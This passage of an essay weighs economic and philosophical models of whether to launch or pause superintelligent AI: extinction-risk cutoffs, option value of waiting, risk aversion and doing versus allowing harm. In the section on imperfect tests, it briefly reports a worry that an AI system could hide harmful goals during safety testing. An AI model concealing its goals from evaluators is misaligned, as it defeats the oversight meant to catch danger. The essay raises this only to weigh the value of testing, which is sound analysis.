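Jones's second model is closer to the launch decision, because the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never does, and all the danger comes at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner discounts the future and counts people born later. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting the AI is better than never adopting it. "Infinite consumption" is an extreme case that some economists call a singularity.

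| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The cutoff is 7.1% because wellbeing has a ceiling. Even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which makes *B* 7/6 and the cutoff 14% before accounting for ordinary growth. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap without AI, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

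If γ is 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10%, the same as the risk in the two-year case. Two people who agree on the danger and the growth could therefore disagree about the launch because of a small difference in γ, such as 1.3 versus 1.7.

Jones rejects log utility partly because it implies that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Judging a theory by its implications is reasonable, but an accelerationist could likewise reject a γ of 3 because it gives too little value to ending poverty.

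Lower death rates sharply increase the risk that can be justified, because the limit on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer life. If the discount rate and the death rate are each 1% a year, a constant stream of wellbeing is worth 1 ÷ 2% = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 1.5%, or about 67 years. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points.

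Jones put the reasoning more plainly in slides for a 2025 talk, arguing that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have. Jones added that it makes no difference to people who die whether cancer or AI killed them.

A common argument for caution is that more wealth is not worth a 10% risk of extinction, and Jones's model supports this for anyone whose γ is 2 or more. But most accelerationists who talk about 170,000 deaths a day are promising longer lives. To rebut them by appealing to diminishing returns, an AI-risk advocate has to show that extra years of life also lose value as they accumulate. Bostrom's models allow for this and still favour fairly early launches.

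When Jones discounts the future much less, the cutoffs for infinite consumption without longer lives fall to 3.1% if γ is 2 and 0.9% if it is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs rise above 90%. They rise partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births per year and doubles the length of life, and the highest acceptable risk is 50%. He uses this example to show that population growth isn't essential to his conclusion, but that growth evidently accounts for much of the 90%.

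Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's planner treats the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Jones admits that treating the risk to everyone as worse could lower the cutoffs.

The economist Philip Trammell objects that the ceiling may not be fixed. People today can buy medicines, foods and electronics that no fortune could have bought a thousand years ago, so the best life that money can buy has improved. If AI led to equally large improvements, the ceiling would rise and Jones's cutoffs would be too low.

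### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones's planner cannot wait for a safer system. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option to wait, along with economic growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. That growth makes running the AI less attractive. With almost log utility, 10% growth while the AI is on and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal number of years to run the AI falls from 37 to 15.

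Houlden then tested a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only if extra consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. Otherwise, the delay in growth reduced welfare more than the lower risk raised it. The largest gain was about 3.3% of the value of the future.

In a further calculation, the planner could choose how long to pause while the risk fell by 10% or 20% a year. The original results included pauses of five and 13 years, but no pause when γ was high. Surprisingly, this would have meant that people who care least about extra wealth should never pause.

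On 14 August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind these results contained an error. It found local optimums, which are choices better than any nearby choice, and missed better ones further away. For example, a one-month pause may be worse than no pause, while a pause of several years is better than either. With the corrected code, pauses are best in some further cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence against pausing. The correction does not mention the results for the six-month pause.

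### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Besides launching or banning AI, a society can pay to make the launch safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens and asks how much income people should give up to reduce the danger.

He starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life in safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

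His main case has a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions:

- The average of the best spending levels was 8.1% of GDP a year.
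- In 65% of the simulations, the best level was at least 1%.
- In 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

None of this counts future generations. If people gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best level in the main case would rise to 29.5%.

However, the main result doesn't seem to follow from its assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations appear to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

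Charging for all ten years has the same effect in the model as making the risk ten times smaller. With a 1% risk, the best level of spending is then zero, and the 15.8% figure applies to a 10% risk instead. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, so someone who accepts that estimate can still use Jones's model to argue for very large spending, if the spending works as well as he assumes. He chose the effectiveness figures to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes.

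### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Diminishing returns lower the value of very good outcomes. A person can also be cautious by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities would. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, separates the two with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has seen. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none.

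The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but it seems reasonable for Sheila to choose the first. Diminishing returns cannot be her reason, because her hundredth bird is worth as much to her as her first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this choice. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each further improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so Sheila values the second reserve at 25 birds and chooses the first.

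In the go/no-go model, the worst outcome of a launch is immediate death, worth zero years, and the improvement is 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x*. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², launching beats the status quo if:

(1 − *x*)² × 1,400 > 40

This requires a chance of success above 17%, so the cutoff falls from 97% to about 83%. The next table combines this weighting with different ceilings.

| Best future, compared with the status quo | Cutoff by expected value | Cutoff with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
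|---|---|---|
| 35 times as good | 97% | 83% |
| Twice as good | 50% | 29% |
| 1.1 times as good | 9% | 5% |

Strong aversion to risk changes little when the gain is enormous. Anyone who thinks a 50% risk is plainly unacceptable probably rejects the claim that the good outcome is 35 times as good, or cares about something other than the years people live.

With the two-year wait, the result depends on whose prospects the government weights. If it applies *p*² to each person's prospects, the wait must cut the launch risk by about 1.3 percentage points, almost the same as the 1.2 points required by expected value, because each person cares only about their total risk of dying, whether during the wait or at the launch. If it applies *p*² to the fate of humanity as a whole, the required cut is only about 0.6 points, because the ordinary deaths during the wait are then a nearly certain loss of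 1.5% of the population, while the launch puts everyone at risk.

So this kind of caution favours delay mainly for people who think a chance of losing everyone is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones's planner ignores this distinction.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

Individuals may be cautious in their own choices, but a government choosing for eight billion people needs a reason to adopt any particular attitude to risk. Buchak proposes that someone who chooses for another person, without knowing their attitude to risk, should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strict. He argues that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to refuse them. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting them decide everything.

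Pettigrew's example is a party of eight climbers roped together. Five would risk a dangerous climb to the summit and three would rather go down. The leader cannot consult them, and he thinks she should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, agree that many people would share this judgement, but say the reason is that the leader would be exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They think consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a willing patient without first measuring the patient's attitude to risk. This better explains the case of the climbers, and it supports Haggstrom's complaint about consent.

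Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a person's attitude to risk shows what is good for that person. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes, and one policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. A second policy gives the same chances of each pattern of benefits, but Ann and Bob sometimes swap places. An impartial government has no reason to prefer either policy, yet Buchak's theory allows both people to prefer the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that such preferences probably reflect judgements about how to pursue goals, which a government need not copy.

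### Could caution favour extinction?

AI-risk advocates who appeal to risk aversion have a further problem, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. Pettigrew imagines four possible futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life:

- a long happy future, worth 10¹⁹ units, with a probability of one in 100,000
- a middling future, worth 10¹¹ units, which is by far the most likely
- extinction within a century, worth 10⁴ units, with a probability of 1%
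- a long miserable future, worth −10¹⁹ units, with a probability of one in ten million

In the miserable future, ten billion people at a time might suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. A donor can support either a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 or one that peacefully raises it by the same amount. Lowering the chance of extinction makes every other future slightly more likely, in proportion to its present chance.

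By expected value, preventing extinction is far better and adds about a billion units, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But if *r*(*p*) is *p* raised to the power 1.5, the tiny chance of the happy future gets a weight of about three in 100 million, while the miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million, nearly five times as much. On this weighting, the cautious donor should help to end humanity. This is only moderate caution, since it would make Sheila indifferent between 35 birds for certain and a 50% chance of 100.

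Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to treat it as proof that something is wrong with the total view or with judging acts only by their results, and he says he is agnostic. He also finds that changing the probability of extinction does not reverse the result. With the exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction would be better if art and knowledge made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, ending humanity would still be better even if they made it eight times as valuable.

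The result depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, the ratio would be the same, but with the exponent of 1.5 the happy future would get about 21 times as much weight as the miserable one. An AI-risk advocate who thinks humanity has a good chance of a long happy future can therefore be moderately averse to risk and still want to prevent extinction. Holding both positions is harder for an advocate who thinks that future is very unlikely, because the weighting shrinks small chances of good outcomes much more than small chances of bad ones.

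Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object on practical grounds that someone who fears a long miserable future could work directly against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming, which would make the better futures more likely and also help people now alive. Trying to hasten extinction might make the miserable future more likely, since few people would cooperate voluntarily and the remaining methods include weapons and great-power war.

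A cautious government should therefore worry about more than whether an AI launch kills everyone. If superintelligence could lock in a cruel regime, an approach that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes counts that danger more heavily than extinction. The danger could be a reason not to launch, but it could also come from a dictatorship's secret project that gained ground during a pause.

### How people actually choose

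The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people actually make risky choices. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In a 1992 paper they estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. They also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

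Loss aversion has a modest effect on the go/no-go model. If people treat 40 years of life as what they already have, a launch risks losing 40 years to gain 1,360. Multiplying the loss by 2.25 lowers the cutoff from 97% to about 94%. The effect would be larger if the launch offered only 40 extra years, with the cutoff falling from 50% to about 31%.

A weakness of loss aversion as a guide to policy is that it depends on the reference point. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one response would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble.

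Either camp can use loss aversion. The public may prefer to gamble on an early launch if a government says that 124 million people will die during a two-year wait, but may prefer to wait if it says that waiting protects eight billion lives. The facts are the same, so loss aversion cannot show which choice is right.

People's habit of overweighting small probabilities is no better as a justification. With the average values from the 1992 paper, people treat a 1% chance of a loss as about 4%, and a 1% chance of a gain as about 5.5%. A government that copied them would give too much weight to small chances of both extinction and utopia, and citizens are better served by a policy that uses the actual probabilities.

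A defender of loss aversion can say that losing something often hurts more than never having had it. Because this affects people's welfare, a calculation should include it wherever it applies, such as when a person loses a job or a home. It does not apply to sudden extinction, which would leave nobody to feel the loss.

If citizens still want a slower launch after seeing the choice described both ways, their preference is more than a reaction to wording, and an elected government has a reason to respect it even if expected value favours speed.

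## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Even someone who is not averse to risk can have a reason to postpone launching an AI system, because a government may know more about the system in two years and cannot undo any deaths the launch causes. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value waiting in such cases while studying wilderness and roads.

### Forests, roads and factories

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) compares developing land with preserving it. Suppose people are deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. Flooding it is irreversible, but if they wait a year they can still build the dam. Nobody yet knows how much the wild valley will be worth to later generations, though this will become clearer with time. Preserving the valley therefore has value beyond its expected benefits, because it lets people act on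 what they learn. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or simply option value.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) came to the same conclusion and applied it to a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

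The reasoning also applies to business. Pindyck (1990) explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm usually cannot recover money spent on a factory, but it can often delay building while it learns more about prices and costs.

### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case launching it is worth 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case launching it is worth −500. Never launching is worth 0. If the government waits one period, a safe system is worth only 90, because people have gone without its benefits in the meantime. A dangerous system does as much harm as before. The choices are worth:

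- launching now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- waiting, learning the truth, and launching only if the system is safe: 0.9 × 90 = 81
- waiting, learning nothing, and launching anyway: 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31

Launching now is worth 40, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which compares it with doing nothing. But launching now also gives up the chance to wait and find out more, which is worth 81, so it is justified only if it is worth more than waiting.

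The option value is the difference between the value of waiting and learning the truth and the value of waiting without learning it, 81 − 31 = 50. All of it comes from learning, which lets the government avoid a 10% chance of losing 500. Waiting without learning is worth 9 less than acting now, which is worth 40. If the chance of learning the truth is *q*, waiting is worth 31 + 50*q*, which is more than 40 when *q* is above 18%.

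*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value can never exceed the value of the information in the whole decision. So anyone who argues for waiting because a launch is irreversible is relying on information still to come, and should be able to say what that information is.

The higher bar can also be expressed as a maximum acceptable risk. If the government had to choose between launching now and never launching, it should launch if the risk of danger is below about 17%. If it could wait and be certain to learn whether launching is dangerous, it should launch now only if the risk is below about 2%. With a 50% chance of learning this, the limit is about 4%. These limits weigh harms and benefits equally, so an AI-risk advocate can demand a much lower risk before launch without discounting the benefits.

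The limits depend on the launch being irreversible. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system soon after launch, the loss from a mistake might be *k* instead of 500. Launching would then be worth 90 − 0.1*k*, which is better than waiting to learn the truth if *k* is less than 90. A hospital that finds its mammogram program unreliable can switch it off and go back to human readers, so it has little reason to wait for certainty. The argument for delay applies to systems that people could not switch off and to other decisions that would be very hard to reverse.

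These results are simplest when the choice is all or nothing, and Hanemann noted that some of them need changing when people can develop a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents evidence that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Someone who will die this year without a new treatment is probably in that position.

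### Slow adoption when damage is permanent

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds this reasoning into a model of AI spreading through an economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back.

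As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best plan is therefore to let the technology spread slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with the following assumptions:

- There is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen, twice the median estimate of existential risk in an earlier survey of AI experts.
- If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average.
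- The damage in each affected sector is between one and five times the sector's output.
- Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back.
- The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%.

The estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

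Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, odd as that seems. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Also, when future gains are very large, losing a few years at the start matters less, much as in Bostrom's argument about settling the galaxies. But if the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

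Part of the delay arises because the two technologies in the example start out equally good, so sectors that switch immediately gain nothing. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case and nine years in the faster one. An AI that was already much better than what it replaced would spread sooner. The economy also continues after the disaster with damaged sectors, so the example does not model extinction.

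Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy they consider is to let low-risk sectors use it freely and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident. Hospitals could then keep their mammogram programs during a pause on superintelligence.

### Learning through use

In this model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had similarly assumed that information about the land would arrive whether or not anyone developed it.

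The economist Joshua Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the economy using it, so nobody can discover the harm in that period without some adoption.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 100 in each period, and that a harmful AI also does 600 of damage in each period, for a net loss of 500. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any way of learning, a government should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below about 17%. If use reveals the truth and the government can withdraw the AI afterwards, it should adopt AI at any chance below about 28%. It accepts a probable loss in the first period because it can use the information in the second. (Two formulas in Gans's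 draft contain slips, so these figures come from solving his model directly.)

If the government cannot withdraw the AI, the effect of learning depends on how worried it was to begin with:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best use in the first period, no learning | Best use in the first period, learning through use |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | about 57% |
| 18% | none | about 45% |

A fairly optimistic government slows down to see how partial adoption goes before it commits itself. A more pessimistic one, which would otherwise have stayed out altogether, tries some AI in order to learn. In both cases the best policy is a limited trial. Gans (2024) also recommended this in an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which opposed a pause and called for more small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

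Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which societies can survive and respond to. His model therefore does not support launching a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, because nobody would be left to use the information if it killed everyone. His argument does support using weaker systems, if their faults resemble those of the stronger systems that follow. Accelerationists who rely on learning through use have to defend that resemblance, while AI-risk advocates who want a pause have to explain how researchers would study dangers that appear only in systems they are not allowed to build.

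*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both through use and through waiting. A firm decides how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned privately or how much it would gain from moving quickly. In the model, the rule that does best in the worst case is a limit on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

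The firm does no harm in the worst-case comparison by going more slowly than the limit, because it can still stop if bad news arrives. The rule also avoids a problem with many other policies, because the regulator never gains from abandoning it later. The model includes no estimate of how tight the limit on AI should be.

### How productive is safety research?

Waiting can also help because researchers use the time to make a system safer. How much it helps depends on their productivity, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive that work is.

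In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. He stresses that these figures are judgements, not measurements.

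The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, set at about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that strict outside oversight would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, each halving takes about 2.9 months even if the company spends all its computing power on safety, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. It therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan estimates.

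Above that level, a company can spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow its original development plan. The delayed plan needs a smaller share of the company's computing power, because the total doubles every six months. After a year's delay, a stage that would have used half of that computing power needs only an eighth.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's fitted figure | What the regulator can promise |
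|---|---|
| Below 57% | No policy keeps both promises |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% | A year of safety work first keeps both promises, with a catastrophe risk of 8% |
| 100% | 7.5 months of safety work first is enough, also with a risk of 8% |

At 69% productivity, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, compared with about 4% at 100% productivity. If the company still spends a full year on safety at 100% productivity, and then gives safety all the computing power it can spare, the risk falls to 2%.

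The thresholds would be the same if the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. But they depend on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, a year of safety work would be enough to keep both promises only if safety research were more productive than the fitted figure.

Slowing down can also raise the risk. If the regulator limits research on stronger models by reserving computing power for customers and safety, but safety research achieves nothing, the company spends longer with each dangerous model and the risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year-long pause at the very beginning would lower the risk by 4.7 points. The early models are fairly safe, and the company would have more computing power afterwards, so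 it would pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that faster progress is not more dangerous in itself, but Gan and Bostrom both seriously worry that it is.

The best time for a pause also depends on how much useful safety research it would produce. If that research is equally productive throughout, Gan finds that a year-long pause works best at the start of the takeoff period, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If the research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing, though the gain from waiting is only about three percentage points. In both cases the pause comes after AI has automated software engineering, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether to pause now.

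### Deaths during the wait

The strongest reason to doubt the simple argument for waiting is that delay also causes irreversible losses, such as deaths during a two-year wait. The OECD makes a similar point in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis. Environmental damage may be irreversible, but so may the cost of a policy to prevent it, such as money already spent on fishing boats that have no other use. Just as Pindyck's firm has a reason to wait before building a factory, a government has a reason to wait before adopting a costly policy that it could not undo.

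The example includes this loss, since a delayed benefit is worth 90 instead of 100. If the government is sure to learn the truth, waiting is better even if the delayed benefit falls to about 45. But in the example, a disaster is also five times as bad as a successful launch is good. The comparison looks very different if only people now alive count and a success gives them the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model.

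Suppose a two-year wait is certain to reveal whether the system is dangerous, and the government never launches a dangerous one. At today's death rate, 98.5% of people survive the wait. People live an average of 1,381 years if the system is safe and their ordinary 40 years if it is dangerous. With a 10% chance of danger, the overall average is 0.9 × 1,381 + 0.1 × 40 = 1,247 years, compared with 1,260 for launching now. Even perfect information does not justify a two-year wait in this example, because avoiding a fatal launch saves each person only 40 years, while each person who dies waiting for a safe launch loses 1,400.

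The answer changes if researchers can use the information to fix the system. If they could make a dangerous system safe in another ten years, the average would rise to about 1,370 years. An AI-risk advocate who accepts Bostrom's figures therefore has to argue that a pause would make superintelligence safe, since only learning that it is unsafe is worth little. On the total view, or with a low ceiling on how good life can get, the loss from a catastrophe is much larger than the gain from a success, and the simple argument works again.

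The irreversible costs of a pause also count against a permanent ban. In the example, a ban is worth 0, less than either launching now or waiting and learning nothing. Banning the technology permanently gives up the option of using it later, just as launching gives up the option of holding back. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to show that the risk is so high that launching would probably never be worthwhile.

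### What a pause can teach

In the example, a pause is worthwhile only if it has more than an 18% chance of revealing the truth. That chance depends on when the pause happens, since researchers probably learn most once they have AGI to study, as Bostrom's models assume. If a pause today had a 10% chance, waiting would be worth 36, less than launching now. If a pause with the finished system in the laboratory had a 60% chance, waiting would be worth 61. A government with enough political support for only one pause should save it until the system is finished.

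Real tests also make mistakes. A test that never flags a safe system as dangerous needs to catch only 18% of dangerous ones to be worth the wait. If it wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, and the government rejects them, it has to catch about 34% of dangerous ones. Haggstrom fears that a system could hide harmful goals during testing. Such a system might pass almost every time, in which case the government would gain very little by waiting.

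### Rivals, and pauses that do not end

The example assumes that the government can still launch after waiting. A rival might launch first, or political opposition might turn the pause into a ban. If a pause led to a permanent loss of the benefit, its value would be 0. When the government is sure to learn the truth, waiting is better than launching now until the chance of such a loss exceeds about half (1 − 40 ÷ 81 = 51%). The limit is lower if it might learn nothing:

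| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Highest acceptable chance of losing the benefit for good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 51% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 18% | 0% |

Supporters of a pause can accept a considerable risk that it never ends if they are confident that researchers will learn a great deal from it. If they think researchers have only a one in four chance of learning anything decisive, they need to be very sure that the pause will end. The risk that another disaster strikes in the meantime lowers the value of waiting, just as the risk of a permanent pause does.

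Unlike a permanent ban, a rival's launch brings both benefits and dangers. If the rival launches at once and its system is exactly as risky, waiting leaves the world no worse off, because it gets the same gamble, worth 40. A government that counts only its own citizens may still consider waiting a loss.

A less careful rival is a more serious problem. If the rival's system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, its launch is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. The government should launch first if the chance of being overtaken is above about 41%, assuming it would have learned the truth by waiting. If it has only a 50% chance of learning the truth, the threshold is about 21%. Both thresholds also assume that launching first would stop the rival from launching. If the rival would launch regardless, the government's launch adds its own danger to the rival's.

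### When irreversibility is only a slogan

The size of the loss from extinction already includes its permanence, on both the total view and the person-affecting view. People often say that extinction deserves extra weight because nobody can undo it, but adding that weight to the full loss counts permanence twice. Irreversibility gives an additional reason to wait only if waiting keeps a choice open and something may happen that would change the choice.

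An AI-risk advocate who appeals to irreversibility should therefore be able to say what researchers would study during a pause and which results would persuade them to support a launch. If no result would, the information is useless to them, and their argument depends entirely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position. In the example, if the risk is 99%, the chance to wait and learn the truth is worth only 0.9, because the government would not have launched anyway.

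The chance to learn is also worth little to someone as optimistic as Barnett. If the risk is 0.1%, launching now is worth 99.4, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 89.9. The argument for waiting is strongest for people between these extremes, who would launch if they had to decide today but might change their minds. At a 10% risk, close to AI researchers' median answer, waiting to learn the truth is worth twice as much as launching now.

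Accelerationists also use irreversibility as a slogan. Deaths during a delay are permanent, but so are deaths after a failed launch. An accelerationist therefore has to estimate how many people would die during the delay and how much the delay would reduce the risk. Someone who warns that China could gain an irreversible lead needs to make the same kind of estimate. In the example, fear of the less careful rival justifies an immediate launch if the government has a 50% chance of being overtaken, but not if the chance is 10% and the government would probably learn the truth by waiting.

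## Causing harm, withholding benefits and the burden of proof

The comparisons so far have been only about outcomes, but many people think it also matters how a death comes about. They think exposing someone to a risk of death is worse than failing to bring them a cure, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Andreessen rejects this distinction when he calls slowing AI "a form of murder". An AI-risk advocate who accepts it can count every benefit of superintelligence and still hold that launching it needs more justification than delaying it.

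Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. In an example from Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to rescue five people from a rising tide. If the driver passes one other person in danger without stopping, most people approve, because five lives are more than one. But if that person is trapped on the road, and the driver would have to run them over to reach the five, most people think the driver must stop, even though driving on would again save five people and leave one dead.

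### The surgeon and the scientist

Two commenters who argued online about Bostrom's 2026 paper disagreed over whether a pause would harm people or withhold a benefit from them. The first, who favoured speed, wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. The second replied that it would only deny them a benefit. People sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure.

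The first commenter then argued that if a gunman stops a surgeon from performing a life-saving operation, the patient has surely been harmed, and that a government that stops AI companies by force does much the same. The second commenter agreed about the gunman but denied that the use of force is what makes this a harm, and gave two more cases to show it.

| Case | Does anyone use force? | Did the patient have a claim to the help? | Second commenter's verdict |
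|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman stops a surgeon from operating | Yes | Yes | The gunman harms the patient |
| A surgeon walks out during an operation | No | Yes | The surgeon harms the patient |
| Someone forces a scientist to retire before finding a cure | Yes | No | The scientist suffers a harm, but future patients do not |
| A scientist chooses to retire before finding a cure | No | No | Nobody harms the patients |

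A government-imposed pause is closest to the forced retirement. It uses force, but no operation has begun, and no patient has a claim to a cure that nobody has discovered. The first commenter could fairly reject the verdict on that case, though. If someone shut a laboratory out of spite a week before it shipped a cure, few people would say the patients had no complaint. Their complaint gets weaker as the cure becomes more distant and less certain, and the cures that superintelligence might bring are distant and uncertain.

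The first commenter also objected that lawsuits are beside the point, because what matters is whether people die. The second conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but blamed the disease. The disagreement then narrowed to the phrase "cause grave harm". The second commenter thought this phrase unfairly set a higher bar for regulation, since people demand more justification for a policy that causes harm than for one that fails to prevent it. Bostrom himself speaks of the "cost" of delay.

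None of the four cases includes the reason for a pause, which is that the launch itself might kill people. A closer case is a police officer who stops an ambulance because its brakes are faulty. If the brakes were likely to fail and kill everyone on board, the officer was right to stop it, even if a patient dies while waiting for another ambulance. If the fault was trivial, the officer bears much of the blame for the death. The verdict depends on how bad the brakes were and how ill the patient was, so we still have to estimate both, even if we distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The first commenter partly accepted this, admitting that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

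An accelerationist can argue that, read literally, the distinction requires extra justification for a pause, because a government that imposes one is acting, not just allowing a company to launch. But governments also have a duty to stop people from harming one another. An official who knowingly let the factory go on emitting carcinogens would be open to criticism, even though the factory caused the harm.

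### Giving extra weight to harm

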